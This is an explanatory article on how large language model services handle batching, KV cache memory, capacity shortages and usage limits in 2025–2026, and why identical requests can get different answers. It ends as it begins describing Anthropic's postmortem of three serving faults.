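Early systems processed requests in fixed batches, and new requests had to wait until the longest answer in the batch was finished. If seven of eight answers take 50 tokens and the eighth takes 1,000, the chip does useful work in only 1,350 of 8,000 token slots, about 17%.

Orca, a serving system that Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues presented in 2022, rebuilt the batch of requests after every step, a method most services now use and call continuous batching. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that a new request then waits for a single step instead of a whole batch.

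When a new request joins a batch, the chip has to read its prompt, which delays the answers already in progress. (Larger batches can also occasionally change an answer's wording.) A common way to shorten these pauses is to cut long prompts into chunks and read one chunk per step alongside the answers in progress. The new request's answer then starts later, and memory traffic increases because the chip has to fetch the cache of all the earlier chunks each time it reads another. Zhong and colleagues count 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 chunk-loads for a prompt in ten chunks, and the number grows with the square of the number of chunks.

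### Fitting conversations into memory

The size of a KV cache is easy to work out for a model whose design is public. Kwon and colleagues do it for OPT-13B, an older model from Meta with 13 billion weights. Each token needs a key and a value, each 5,120 numbers long, at each of 40 layers, and each number takes two bytes:

2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB per token

Llama 3 70B, also from Meta, has 80 layers and splits its attention into parallel parts called heads. It stores keys and values for eight sets of heads, with 128 numbers per set:

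2 × 8 × 128 × 80 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

Llama 3 70B needs less than half as much key-value cache memory per token as OPT-13B, despite being five times larger, because eight attention heads share each set of keys and values. A 100,000-token conversation, which the model's 3.1 version can accept, still takes about 33 GB.

An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, and the weights of Llama 3 70B take about 140 GB. If an operator spreads the model over four chips, at most 180 GB of their combined 320 GB is left for caches. That is enough for roughly 150 conversations the size of the train ticket one (3,500 tokens) but only five of 100,000 tokens, so one user with a very long document can take up as much cache memory as about 30 ordinary users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these figures for their main models, which may well store their caches more compactly, but the trade-off is the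 same. Kwon and colleagues also point out that the H100 more than doubled the calculating speed of its predecessor, the A100, while the maximum memory stayed at 80 GB.

Before 2023, systems wasted much of this memory. They stored each request's cache in one continuous block and reserved enough space for the longest answer allowed, perhaps 2,048 tokens, even if the model wrote only 50. In tests of such systems, Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held useful data.

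vLLM uses paging, a technique borrowed from operating systems. It cuts each cache into small blocks, places them wherever there is room, and keeps a table of where they are. A request gets a new block only when it has filled the last one, so the waste is less than one block per sequence. Requests that start with the same text can also share blocks, which helps when every user's input begins with the same system prompt. vLLM served two to four times as many requests as earlier systems, including Orca's design, at the same delay.

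Paging slows the model down. The software that compares queries with keys is normally written for a cache stored in one piece, so engineers have to rewrite it to jump between blocks. In *vAttention*, Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) measured paged versions that were up to 37% slower at reading prompts in one widely used library and up to 42% slower in another. The slowdown in writing answers was at most 12% in the first library. These are worst cases for a single step of the calculation. In one complete serving system, they saw delays rise by no more than about 5%, which is small given that paging fits several times as many users on a chip.

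Paging also lets a system accept more conversations than it can hold if they all run long. When memory runs out, the software moves some users' caches to slower memory, or deletes them and recomputes them later. Those users see their answers stop mid-sentence and resume after a while.

### Separating reading from writing

Zhong and colleagues proposed a more drastic fix for the conflict between reading prompts and writing answers, which is to do them on different chips. One group of chips reads the prompt and produces the first token, then sends the KV cache to another group, which writes the rest of the answer.

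DistServe illustrates the gain from using separate chips to read prompts and write answers. Its example is a 13-billion-weight model on A100 chips, with 512-token prompts and 64-token answers. A chip doing both jobs could handle about 1.6 requests a second with 90% of them on time. A chip that only read prompts managed 5.6, and one that only wrote answers managed 10. Two reading chips and one writing chip could therefore handle 10 requests a second, or 3.3 per chip, about twice the rate of a chip doing both jobs. In the full tests, DistServe handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as the systems it was compared with, though that was the best result from several workloads, and those systems have improved since.

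The cache has to travel between the machines. For the ticket conversation, the cache is about 1 GB, which takes 0.08 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit network link. For a 100,000-token conversation, sending it takes about 2.6 seconds, long enough for a user to notice unless the network is faster or the software starts sending early. Each group of chips also needs its own copy of the weights.

By 2026, reading prompts and writing answers on separate machines had become an important design for large services, according to *HexAGenT* (2026). The paper also describes the extra work for the scheduler, which must choose a machine for each stage and when a request enters each queue. A delay at one stage holds up the next. The benefits, according to *Prorsa* (2026), are that prompts no longer block answers and that operators can choose the type and number of chips for each stage.

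Whether it helps to separate prompt processing from answer generation depends on the traffic. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) examined requests from a large commercial service, scaled down to fit a smaller model. The median prompt had 3,569 tokens, the median answer had 50, and the median ratio of prompt to answer tokens was about 70 to 1. NVIDIA advises users of its Dynamo serving software to separate the stages when the ratio exceeds 8 to 1, provided the network is fast. The ticket conversation's ratio of 6 to 1 is below that threshold, and the ratio for a reasoning model that writes thousands of hidden tokens would be much lower.

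*When Does Decomposition Help?* (November 2026) replayed identical traffic through five setups with the same total hardware. Of the 129,825 requests scheduled, 127,879 succeeded. A fixed split between chips that read prompts and chips that write answers did not help. If prompts get longer at noon and answers get longer at night, a fixed split leaves one group of chips idle while the other falls behind. This is compatible with DistServe's results, because much of its advantage came from choosing the split to suit the workload. An operator who copies the design without that planning may gain nothing.

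### What an operator can do when demand exceeds capacity

Better scheduling delays the point at which a service runs out of chips. After that, somebody has to go without.

| Response | What the user notices | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let requests queue | Slow answers | Everyone, and agents with many steps most of all |
| Refuse some requests | An error or a "try again later" message | Whoever arrives at the busiest time |
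| Cap usage | A wait until the allowance resets | Heavy users |
| Favor some customers | Good service or bad, depending on the plan | People on free and cheap plans |
| Offer a smaller model | Quick but weaker answers | People with hard questions, who may not notice the switch |
| Add chips | Nothing at first, then shorter waits | The company, and later perhaps its customers through prices |

Queueing is about the worst response to a long overload, although it looks like the fairest. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, 110 arrive, and users expect an answer to start within ten seconds. The queue grows by ten requests every second. After 100 seconds, a new request has to wait ten seconds, and from then on every answer starts late, so goodput is zero even though the chips are fully busy. If the service had refused ten of every 110 requests from the beginning, it could have served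 the other 100 on time.

Adding chips takes money and time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. They lose customers if they buy too little, and unused chips reduce their profits if they buy too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying, and Axios reported in April that he would rather lose some customers temporarily than take that risk. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026) quotes an analyst who said that when new capacity arrives late, the remaining options are to limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing power elsewhere.

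A company can also free up some of its own chips. Axios cites a source who says Anthropic schedules the training of new models around peak hours, so part of the shortage falls on its research. Lowering the default effort setting also frees up chips, but it makes some answers worse.

### Usage limits in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's limits are the best example of these choices because the company changed them often. Most of the changes concerned Claude Code, the coding agent included in Claude's paid plans. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so someone who runs several agents all day can cost the company far more than someone who asks a few questions.

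Claude Code has always had a five-hour limit, which restricts short bursts of heavy use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an additional weekly limit, starting August 28, and said it would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Vonk (2026) points out in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that Anthropic has not updated that figure, so outsiders don't know what share of users now reach the limit. The $20 Pro plan allowed 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet, the mid-sized model of the time. The $200 Max plan allowed 240 to 480 hours with Sonnet, plus 24 to 40 with the larger Opus. The ranges are wide because working on a large codebase uses many more tokens per hour than working on a small one.

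Demand then grew very quickly. Anthropic cited "unprecedented demand" during an outage in early March 2026, and Carrier Management (2026) reported that paid subscribers had more than doubled since October. Late that month, the company tightened its limits on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026). Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, called the change "frustrating" but said that efficiency improvements would soften it. The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) compared the change to a utility asking people to save power to prevent a neighborhood blackout. OpenAI responded to the peak-hour caps by promising to double its own limits, according to Axios.

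A peak-hour cap is a sensible way to manage the queue, since a request at midnight uses chips that would otherwise be idle. But it most affects people who use the tool for work, because they can't easily change their working hours.

In April, some users found that Anthropic's $20 plan no longer included Claude Code. After protests, Anthropic said this was a test on a small share of users, Axios reported in *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*. The same month, GitHub paused new sign-ups for its coding assistant, Copilot, according to LongYield. Pausing sign-ups protects existing customers but shuts out new ones. Some subscribers suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening its models to save chips, which the company denied, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic later blamed engineering mistakes for a decline in Claude Code's quality and reset everyone's usage limits.

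More chips allowed Anthropic to ease its usage limits in May. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was doubling the five-hour limits for Claude Code, ending the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max users, and raising its API limits. It attributed the changes to new computing deals. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic had taken the entire capacity of SpaceX's data center in Memphis. Vonk puts that capacity at more than 220,000 chips, available within the month. New capacity normally takes much longer, but this data center already existed.

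A week later, Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limits by 50%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) excluded free plans and left the limits for ordinary Claude chats unchanged. The company moved the end date from July 13 to July 19, then to August 19, then to August 31. With the last extension, it warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. Vonk's explanation for the short extensions is that a company has to honor a permanent increase even on its busiest day, but can choose when a promotion ends. This is one user's interpretation, but it fits the order of events, since the permanent increase in the five-hour limit came with new chips.

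On August 29, Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits by 25% from September 14, and keep the existing 50% increase until then. Users would therefore go from 150% of the old standard to 125%, a 17% cut, which Anthropic acknowledged in the notice. Reece (2026), a software developer who quoted the notice on his blog, had to read it several times before he saw that it was bad news. The new limit was still 25% higher than the one in April, but people who had arranged their work around the summer's allowance would get less usage for the same price.

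Other companies rationed in less visible ways, such as offering a smaller model. Google limited free Gemini accounts to its lightest model in October, though its reason may not have been high demand.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. US law required it to set out the risks to its business in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the filing lists failure to secure enough computing power as a significant risk. Anthropic rents most of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". The risk is not remote, since Google's chief executive had described his own company as short of capacity three months before the filing.

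In the spring, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported that Claude's uptime had slipped because server capacity was not keeping pace with demand. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that uptime for Claude's core services was around 99.1% by the time of the deal, which would mean almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Some of that downtime surely had causes other than a shortage of chips.

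Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure. It has also begun leasing equipment for its own data centers, partly to depend less on its competitors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. This gives Anthropic a reason to buy less capacity than it would need at its busiest hour, even when demand is growing fast.

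Most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to research and development. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for that purpose and $2.4 billion on producing tokens for customers, according to Kahn. In principle, the company could relieve a shortage by moving chips from research to customers, where the hardware suits both. But that would slow progress on its next models, and it could lose the same customers if it fell behind its competitors.

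About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year came from businesses that pay for what they use. Extra use by these customers brings in money, while extra use by subscribers on a flat fee only adds to costs. When chips are scarce, the company therefore has a financial reason to make subscribers wait first, though neither Forlini nor Kahn reports that it does so. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would let it order chips with more confidence. Monthly subscribers offer no such certainty, and the company can change their usage limits with two weeks' notice.

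## Repeatability: whether the same request gets the same answer

Suppose the subscriber with the train ticket asks about her refund, then asks again in a new chat an hour later. The first reply begins "Yes, you can get your money back until noon on Friday." The second begins "You can still claim a refund if you apply before 12 on Friday." Some people would call these replies consistent and others wouldn't, because the word has at least four meanings.

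The strictest test is identical output, bit for bit, and the service fails it because the two replies are worded differently. It passes if she only wants the same final answer, since both replies say yes and give the same deadline. She could also reword the question. If she types "Is it too late to cancel this?", the model receives different tokens, so she shouldn't expect the same sentences back, but the verdict and the deadline should stay the same. Sameness can also mean keeping the same tone, length and habits over time. A service that answered her briefly for months and now opens every reply with three paragraphs of caveats has changed in this sense, even if it is still right about Friday.

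Companies advertise a model's manner as a feature. Google, for instance, says a recent Flash-Lite model has better "persona consistency" than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But researchers have mostly studied whether repeated requests produce identical text or identical answers, which a program can check easily.

### Two askings are seldom the same request

The service sends the model the earlier conversation, any saved notes and often today's date along with the user's question, so the input has usually changed when the user asks again. *Dating the Model* (2026) examined these hidden dates and found that a model given a fixed date returned identical outputs on repeated runs. The date should matter for a refund question, because a deadline may have passed overnight.

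Sampling also adds randomness by design. With the probabilities in the earlier refund example, two independent draws would give the same opening word only about 51% of the time (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²). Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises that to about 77%.

Researchers test whether a service gives the same answer to the same request by repeatedly sending identical input through its API, with the temperature set to 0 where the model allows it.

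### Why temperature zero does not give identical output

With sampling switched off, identical token scores would always produce identical text, but rounding makes the scores vary slightly from run to run.

Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent. Each sum is rounded to fit, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three digits has to add 1,230, 4 and 4, which total exactly 1,238. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds it to 1,230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

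Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. A machine that adds from left to right gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, but one that cancels the two large numbers first gets 0.1. The company also took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

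Each score depends on many numbers, and the model computes each of those by adding thousands of products, so adding them in a different order changes the scores slightly. This usually doesn't affect the reply, because the most likely token scores well above the others. But if "Yes" scores 14.21 and "You" scores 14.20, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order, and the reply then opens with a different word. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the reply may differ too.

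In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, one at a time, and then sent them again at six a second so that the server had to batch them. The two versions of each reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens before diverging, and some matched for all 512 tokens. After the first mismatch, though, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

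Long answers have more chances to diverge. If each token had a 99.9% chance of matching, independently of the others, two 500-token answers would match completely about 61% of the time. Two 5,000-token answers, a modest length for a reasoning model, would match less than 1% of the time. These figures are rough because real ties cluster at certain words. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is worse in reasoning models, where small rounding differences near the start can grow into different chains of reasoning.

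### Why the order of addition changes

The usual explanation for why the same request gets different answers is that chips do many calculations in parallel. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. If each core added its share to a common total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on which cores happened to be fastest, and the rounding would vary at random.

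Thinking Machines Lab argues that a GPU doesn't normally add numbers in the order its cores finish when a language model is producing an answer. As part of its evidence, the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time, even though many cores were working in parallel. Adding in finishing order, called an atomic add, is normally unnecessary because there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums. When there isn't, the software can split a sum into fixed parts and combine them in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. Atomic adds matter more in some training calculations.

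A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return exactly the same answers. But the size of the batch that a request joins depends on how busy the service is. Batch size affects how the work is divided among the chip's cores by the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums. With a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

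The company demonstrated this with a single matrix multiplication. It multiplied a row by a matrix, first by itself and then together with 2,047 other rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The error is small, since the products in the sum ran up to a million each, but mathematically the other rows should have made no difference.

Other users' messages affect her answer only through the amount of work on the chip, so the variation reveals nothing about what they wrote. It looks random to her because she can't see or control the traffic. The company says servers that run on ordinary processors or on Google's AI chips have the same problem.

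The KV cache can also change the order of addition. Suppose the software adds up attention results in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens of a conversation are already in the cache when 48 new ones arrive. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs five blocks, three for the old tokens and two for the new ones. If the cache is gone and it processes all 128 tokens together, it needs only four. A user's answer could therefore depend on whether the machine still held the cache from her last message.

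### The Feynman experiment

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its reasoning switched off. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time.

The 1,000 completions included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so the chance that two completions picked at random were identical was below 8%. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true. Those eight completions account for at most eight of the 80 texts, so most of the texts must have diverged later.

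The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

A test of one prompt on one model is narrow, but later experiments with other models point the same way. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school-level math problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0 under three loads: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. Changing only the load altered Qwen's text on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. It altered Llama's text on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. With the server's deterministic mode on, the load did not change the text.

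Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, switched batch invariance on and off on one machine running Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Eight concurrent senders submitted 70 prompts, five times each. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those from a run with one request at a time. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts.

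These are strong tests of the mechanism on open models, but they can't establish how much of the variation in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini comes from batching, because nobody outside those companies can hold the rest of the serving stack constant. The services also run on mixed hardware, and compiler and precision bugs can make one server's answers worse than another's.

### What identical output costs

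Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they do without some optimizations. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Its ordinary server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary server. The company said it had not put much work into making the deterministic versions fast.

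Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine, built the same idea into their software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that the deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34%. In 50 trials of one test, which varied how much of a long text the prompts shared, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. SGLang can also repeat an answer at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies the same input and the same seed, which determines the random numbers used for sampling. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

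A server normally has to apply batch-invariant kernels to the whole batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in one batch at 931 tokens a second. When just one of them needed repeatable output, the speed for all 11 fell to about 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, then checks the requests that need repeatability by replaying short stretches of their tokens in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If the replayed tokens differ, it continues from the last matching token. With LLM-42, the same 11 requests ran at 911 tokens a second.

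Other researchers have since looked for methods with less overhead. *MarginGate* (2026) checks a token only when the model's top choices were nearly tied, which is where rounding can change the outcome. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%. Its method instead keeps most of the fast kernels and pads each batch to a fixed size.

Xin and colleagues report the smallest slowdown so far for a general method. They noticed that many fast kernels already give the same result in any batch, as long as the software doesn't switch between kernels when the batch changes. Their method, Detent, fixes the few values that determine the choice of kernel and tunes them for the expected traffic. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM.

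The performance penalty for repeatability has clearly fallen since September 2025, though the tests used different models, machines and workloads, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The tuning is also a weak point for a consumer service, because its traffic changes from hour to hour. In the worst case, settings that Xin and colleagues had tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long as the right settings when long documents arrived. A company that is short of chips, as Google and Anthropic both were in 2026, would notice even a 5% loss of capacity.

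AI companies may have a stronger reason to make models repeatable in training than in serving. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model according to how well its own answers score, and rounding differences between the machines that generate the answers and those that adjust the model can spoil the result. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary kernels but kept rising with Detent.

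### How much answers vary in practice

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. On a set of navigation puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 99.6% of questions, but wrote identical text for only 46%. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for half the questions and never wrote identical text all ten times. Longer outputs varied more. When the team ran a small Llama model on its own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, the results repeated exactly.

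Those models are old now, but the gap between hosted and private models has persisted. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a March 2026 preprint covering eight models and 4,104 experiments, found that models behind APIs reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. The meaning rarely changed much, and the differing outputs scored above 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity.

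Suzuki's tests are more useful for judging current services, because they separate the verdict from the wording and use models from autumn 2026. Each of the 70 prompts contained public documents about blood glucose meters and asked whether they satisfied a regulatory requirement. The model had to answer Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine, give a reason, and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times a day on two days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts had something change within the first day, for models that Suzuki reached through their makers' own APIs.

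| Model | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 3 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 70 |

One prompt asked whether a study had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. On the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered Satisfied once, Not satisfied once and Cannot determine three times. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the evidence given for it, which an expert would check, often changed. Testing on a single day could also mislead, because Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict within a day but gave a different one on the second day for one or two prompts.

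Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for this kind of assessment, which is a potential conflict of interest. Five repeats can also miss a rare change. The table doesn't measure correctness, so a model near the top could be consistently wrong.

Sampling probably causes more of the variation in the newest models than rounding does, because most of them no longer let anyone turn it off. OpenAI (2023) offered developers a seed and said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the other settings matched. Since then, companies have been removing such controls. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 dropped the temperature setting, and according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any temperature a developer sets. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends changing the reasoning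 level or fixing the output format instead.

Lowering the reasoning level didn't make verdicts more repeatable in Suzuki's study. Of the eight deployments that allowed it, seven changed their verdict on more prompts at the lowest setting than at the default, and GPT-6 Luna's count rose from 14 prompts to 42. Of all 14 deployments, eight rejected a temperature of 0, four ignored it, and only two, both Claude Haiku 4.5 through different routes, ran at 0.

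A tester may not notice that the temperature setting has no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own API returns an error if a request to a reasoning model sets the temperature, but the same request sent through OpenRouter returned a normal answer.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Benchmark scores barely reflect this inconsistency. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times with GPT-4o mini, and the total varied by only 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs.

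The scores hold steady because the changes largely cancel out. In the math experiment by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B changed its final answer on 33 problems as the load varied, yet its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Stable accuracy is enough for comparing two models, but a user with one question gets only one of those answers. Counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right on every attempt would make the changes visible.

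### Whether anyone needs identical text

Most people who ask about a train ticket don't care about the exact wording, and someone who asks ten times for a birthday toast would want different ones. Gond and colleagues built a system for repeatable output but left it off by default, partly because creative work benefits from variety. Much of the variation is harmless even in technical work. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at a temperature of 0. Every version was correct, and they differed in things like variable names and comments.

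Variation can also be informative. If the subscriber asks twice in separate chats and gets a yes and a no, she learns that the ticket conditions are hard to interpret and that she should ring the railway. She would not learn this from a service that always returned the same text. Such a service would also repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones, as Suzuki acknowledges.

 

For casual chat, this objection is convincing. It is weaker where someone has to check the answer later or where software reads it.

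Auditors have the clearest need for repeatable answers. Medical device manufacturers have to keep their technical records for at least ten years. If an expert's judgment rested partly on a model's assessment, an auditor may want to run the assessment again to see what the expert saw. Saved outputs show what the model wrote, but not whether the approved system would still write it. Suzuki adds that repeatable output makes changes easy to trace. If a company replaces a model or edits a document and then reruns everything, any difference comes from that change. With a service whose answers vary anyway, the company needs many runs to tell the effect of a change from noise.

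Engineers have a similar problem when an agent fails halfway through a long task. They want to replay the run exactly, change one step, and see whether the failure goes away. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports an attempt to do this by resending saved requests to a hosted model with the same seed. None of the four outputs that could be compared matched the original. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four is a tiny sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but either way an engineer could not rely on replaying the run to find the bug.

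Automated pipelines have trouble with differences that a person would overlook. Atil and colleagues give the example of "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer", which mean the same to a reader but could break a program that expects one of them. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers of an automated security tool who scanned unchanged code a second time and got a different number of findings. The cause was ordinary sampling, repeated over a long series of decisions. Lowering the temperature helps a little in such cases, but letting ordinary software make some of the decisions helps much more, because it leaves fewer places where two runs can differ.

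Most pipelines don't need identical wording. A fixed output format lets them parse the answer, and a stable verdict solves most of their other problems. Only auditing and exact replay require identical text, and they make up a small share of a consumer service's traffic. Slowing every user's answer to support them would be hard to justify, which is a good argument for methods like LLM-42 that slow only the requests that need identical text.

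### What a paying user can reasonably expect

Subscribers shouldn't expect identical text when they repeat a request. The app doesn't offer the settings for it, and even through the API, none of Suzuki's 14 deployments gave identical output every time for every prompt. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for developers, states that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.

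When a question has a clear answer, users can reasonably expect to get the same one each time. If the ticket conditions plainly allow a refund until Friday, a reply that says otherwise is an error, even if it results from random sampling. Consistency is harder to expect on close calls. In Suzuki's tests, two runs gave different verdicts about 5% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and 8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those prompts included very long regulatory documents, so answers to an ordinary question about a ticket would probably be more consistent. When the answer matters, asking again in a new chat is a quick check, although two matching answers can both be wrong.

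A user should be able to expect the same verdict when she rewords a question, because she can't know which wording the model handles best. Evidence on how often she gets it is limited. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with slightly altered prompts at a temperature of 0. The share of distinct outputs rose from 24% with exact repeats to 57% with altered prompts for GPT-4o mini, and from 9% to 27% for a small Llama model. But these figures count different texts rather than different verdicts, and a changed question should change some of the words in the answer. The rate of contradictory answers must be lower, and the study doesn't report it.

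She can partly control the manner of the answers by asking for short ones, and the service can save that preference. She can reasonably expect the tone and format to hold within one conversation, though less so in a long one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models stayed unreliable over many turns even at a temperature of 0, as small differences built up from one turn to the next. Her subscription doesn't assure her of the same tone and format from month to month, because the company can replace the model or rewrite the system prompt at any time.

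## Equivalence: whether the same model behaves alike on every server

Equivalence means that the same weights give the same quality of answer on any chip, in any region and through any cloud provider. Suppose the subscriber with the train ticket and a colleague with the same ticket ask the same question at the same moment. The router sends her message to servers with NVIDIA chips and his to servers with Google's chips in another region. They should be equally likely to get the right deadline.

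A service can be repeatable without being equivalent. For example, one group of servers might give the right deadline 95% of the time, while another, with the same weights but a faulty setting, gives it 85% of the time. Both rates could hold steady for months, and an engineer who tested only one group would see nothing wrong. Two groups can also be equivalent without being repeatable, if their answers vary between requests in the same way.

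Two deployments are strictly equivalent if, for every prompt, they produce each possible answer with the same probability. Real deployments seldom meet this standard because of rounding differences. Users need only a looser equivalence, in which any difference is too small to make their answers worse.

Even loose equivalence takes work. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own apps and API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimized software, so engineers have to check every change on every platform, and in August 2025 those checks failed.

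### Anthropic's three faults

In early August, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and did not open an investigation until late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on September 17, traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the serving stack.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
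|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix from September 4 |
| Corrupted tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | August 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rolled back from September 4 |

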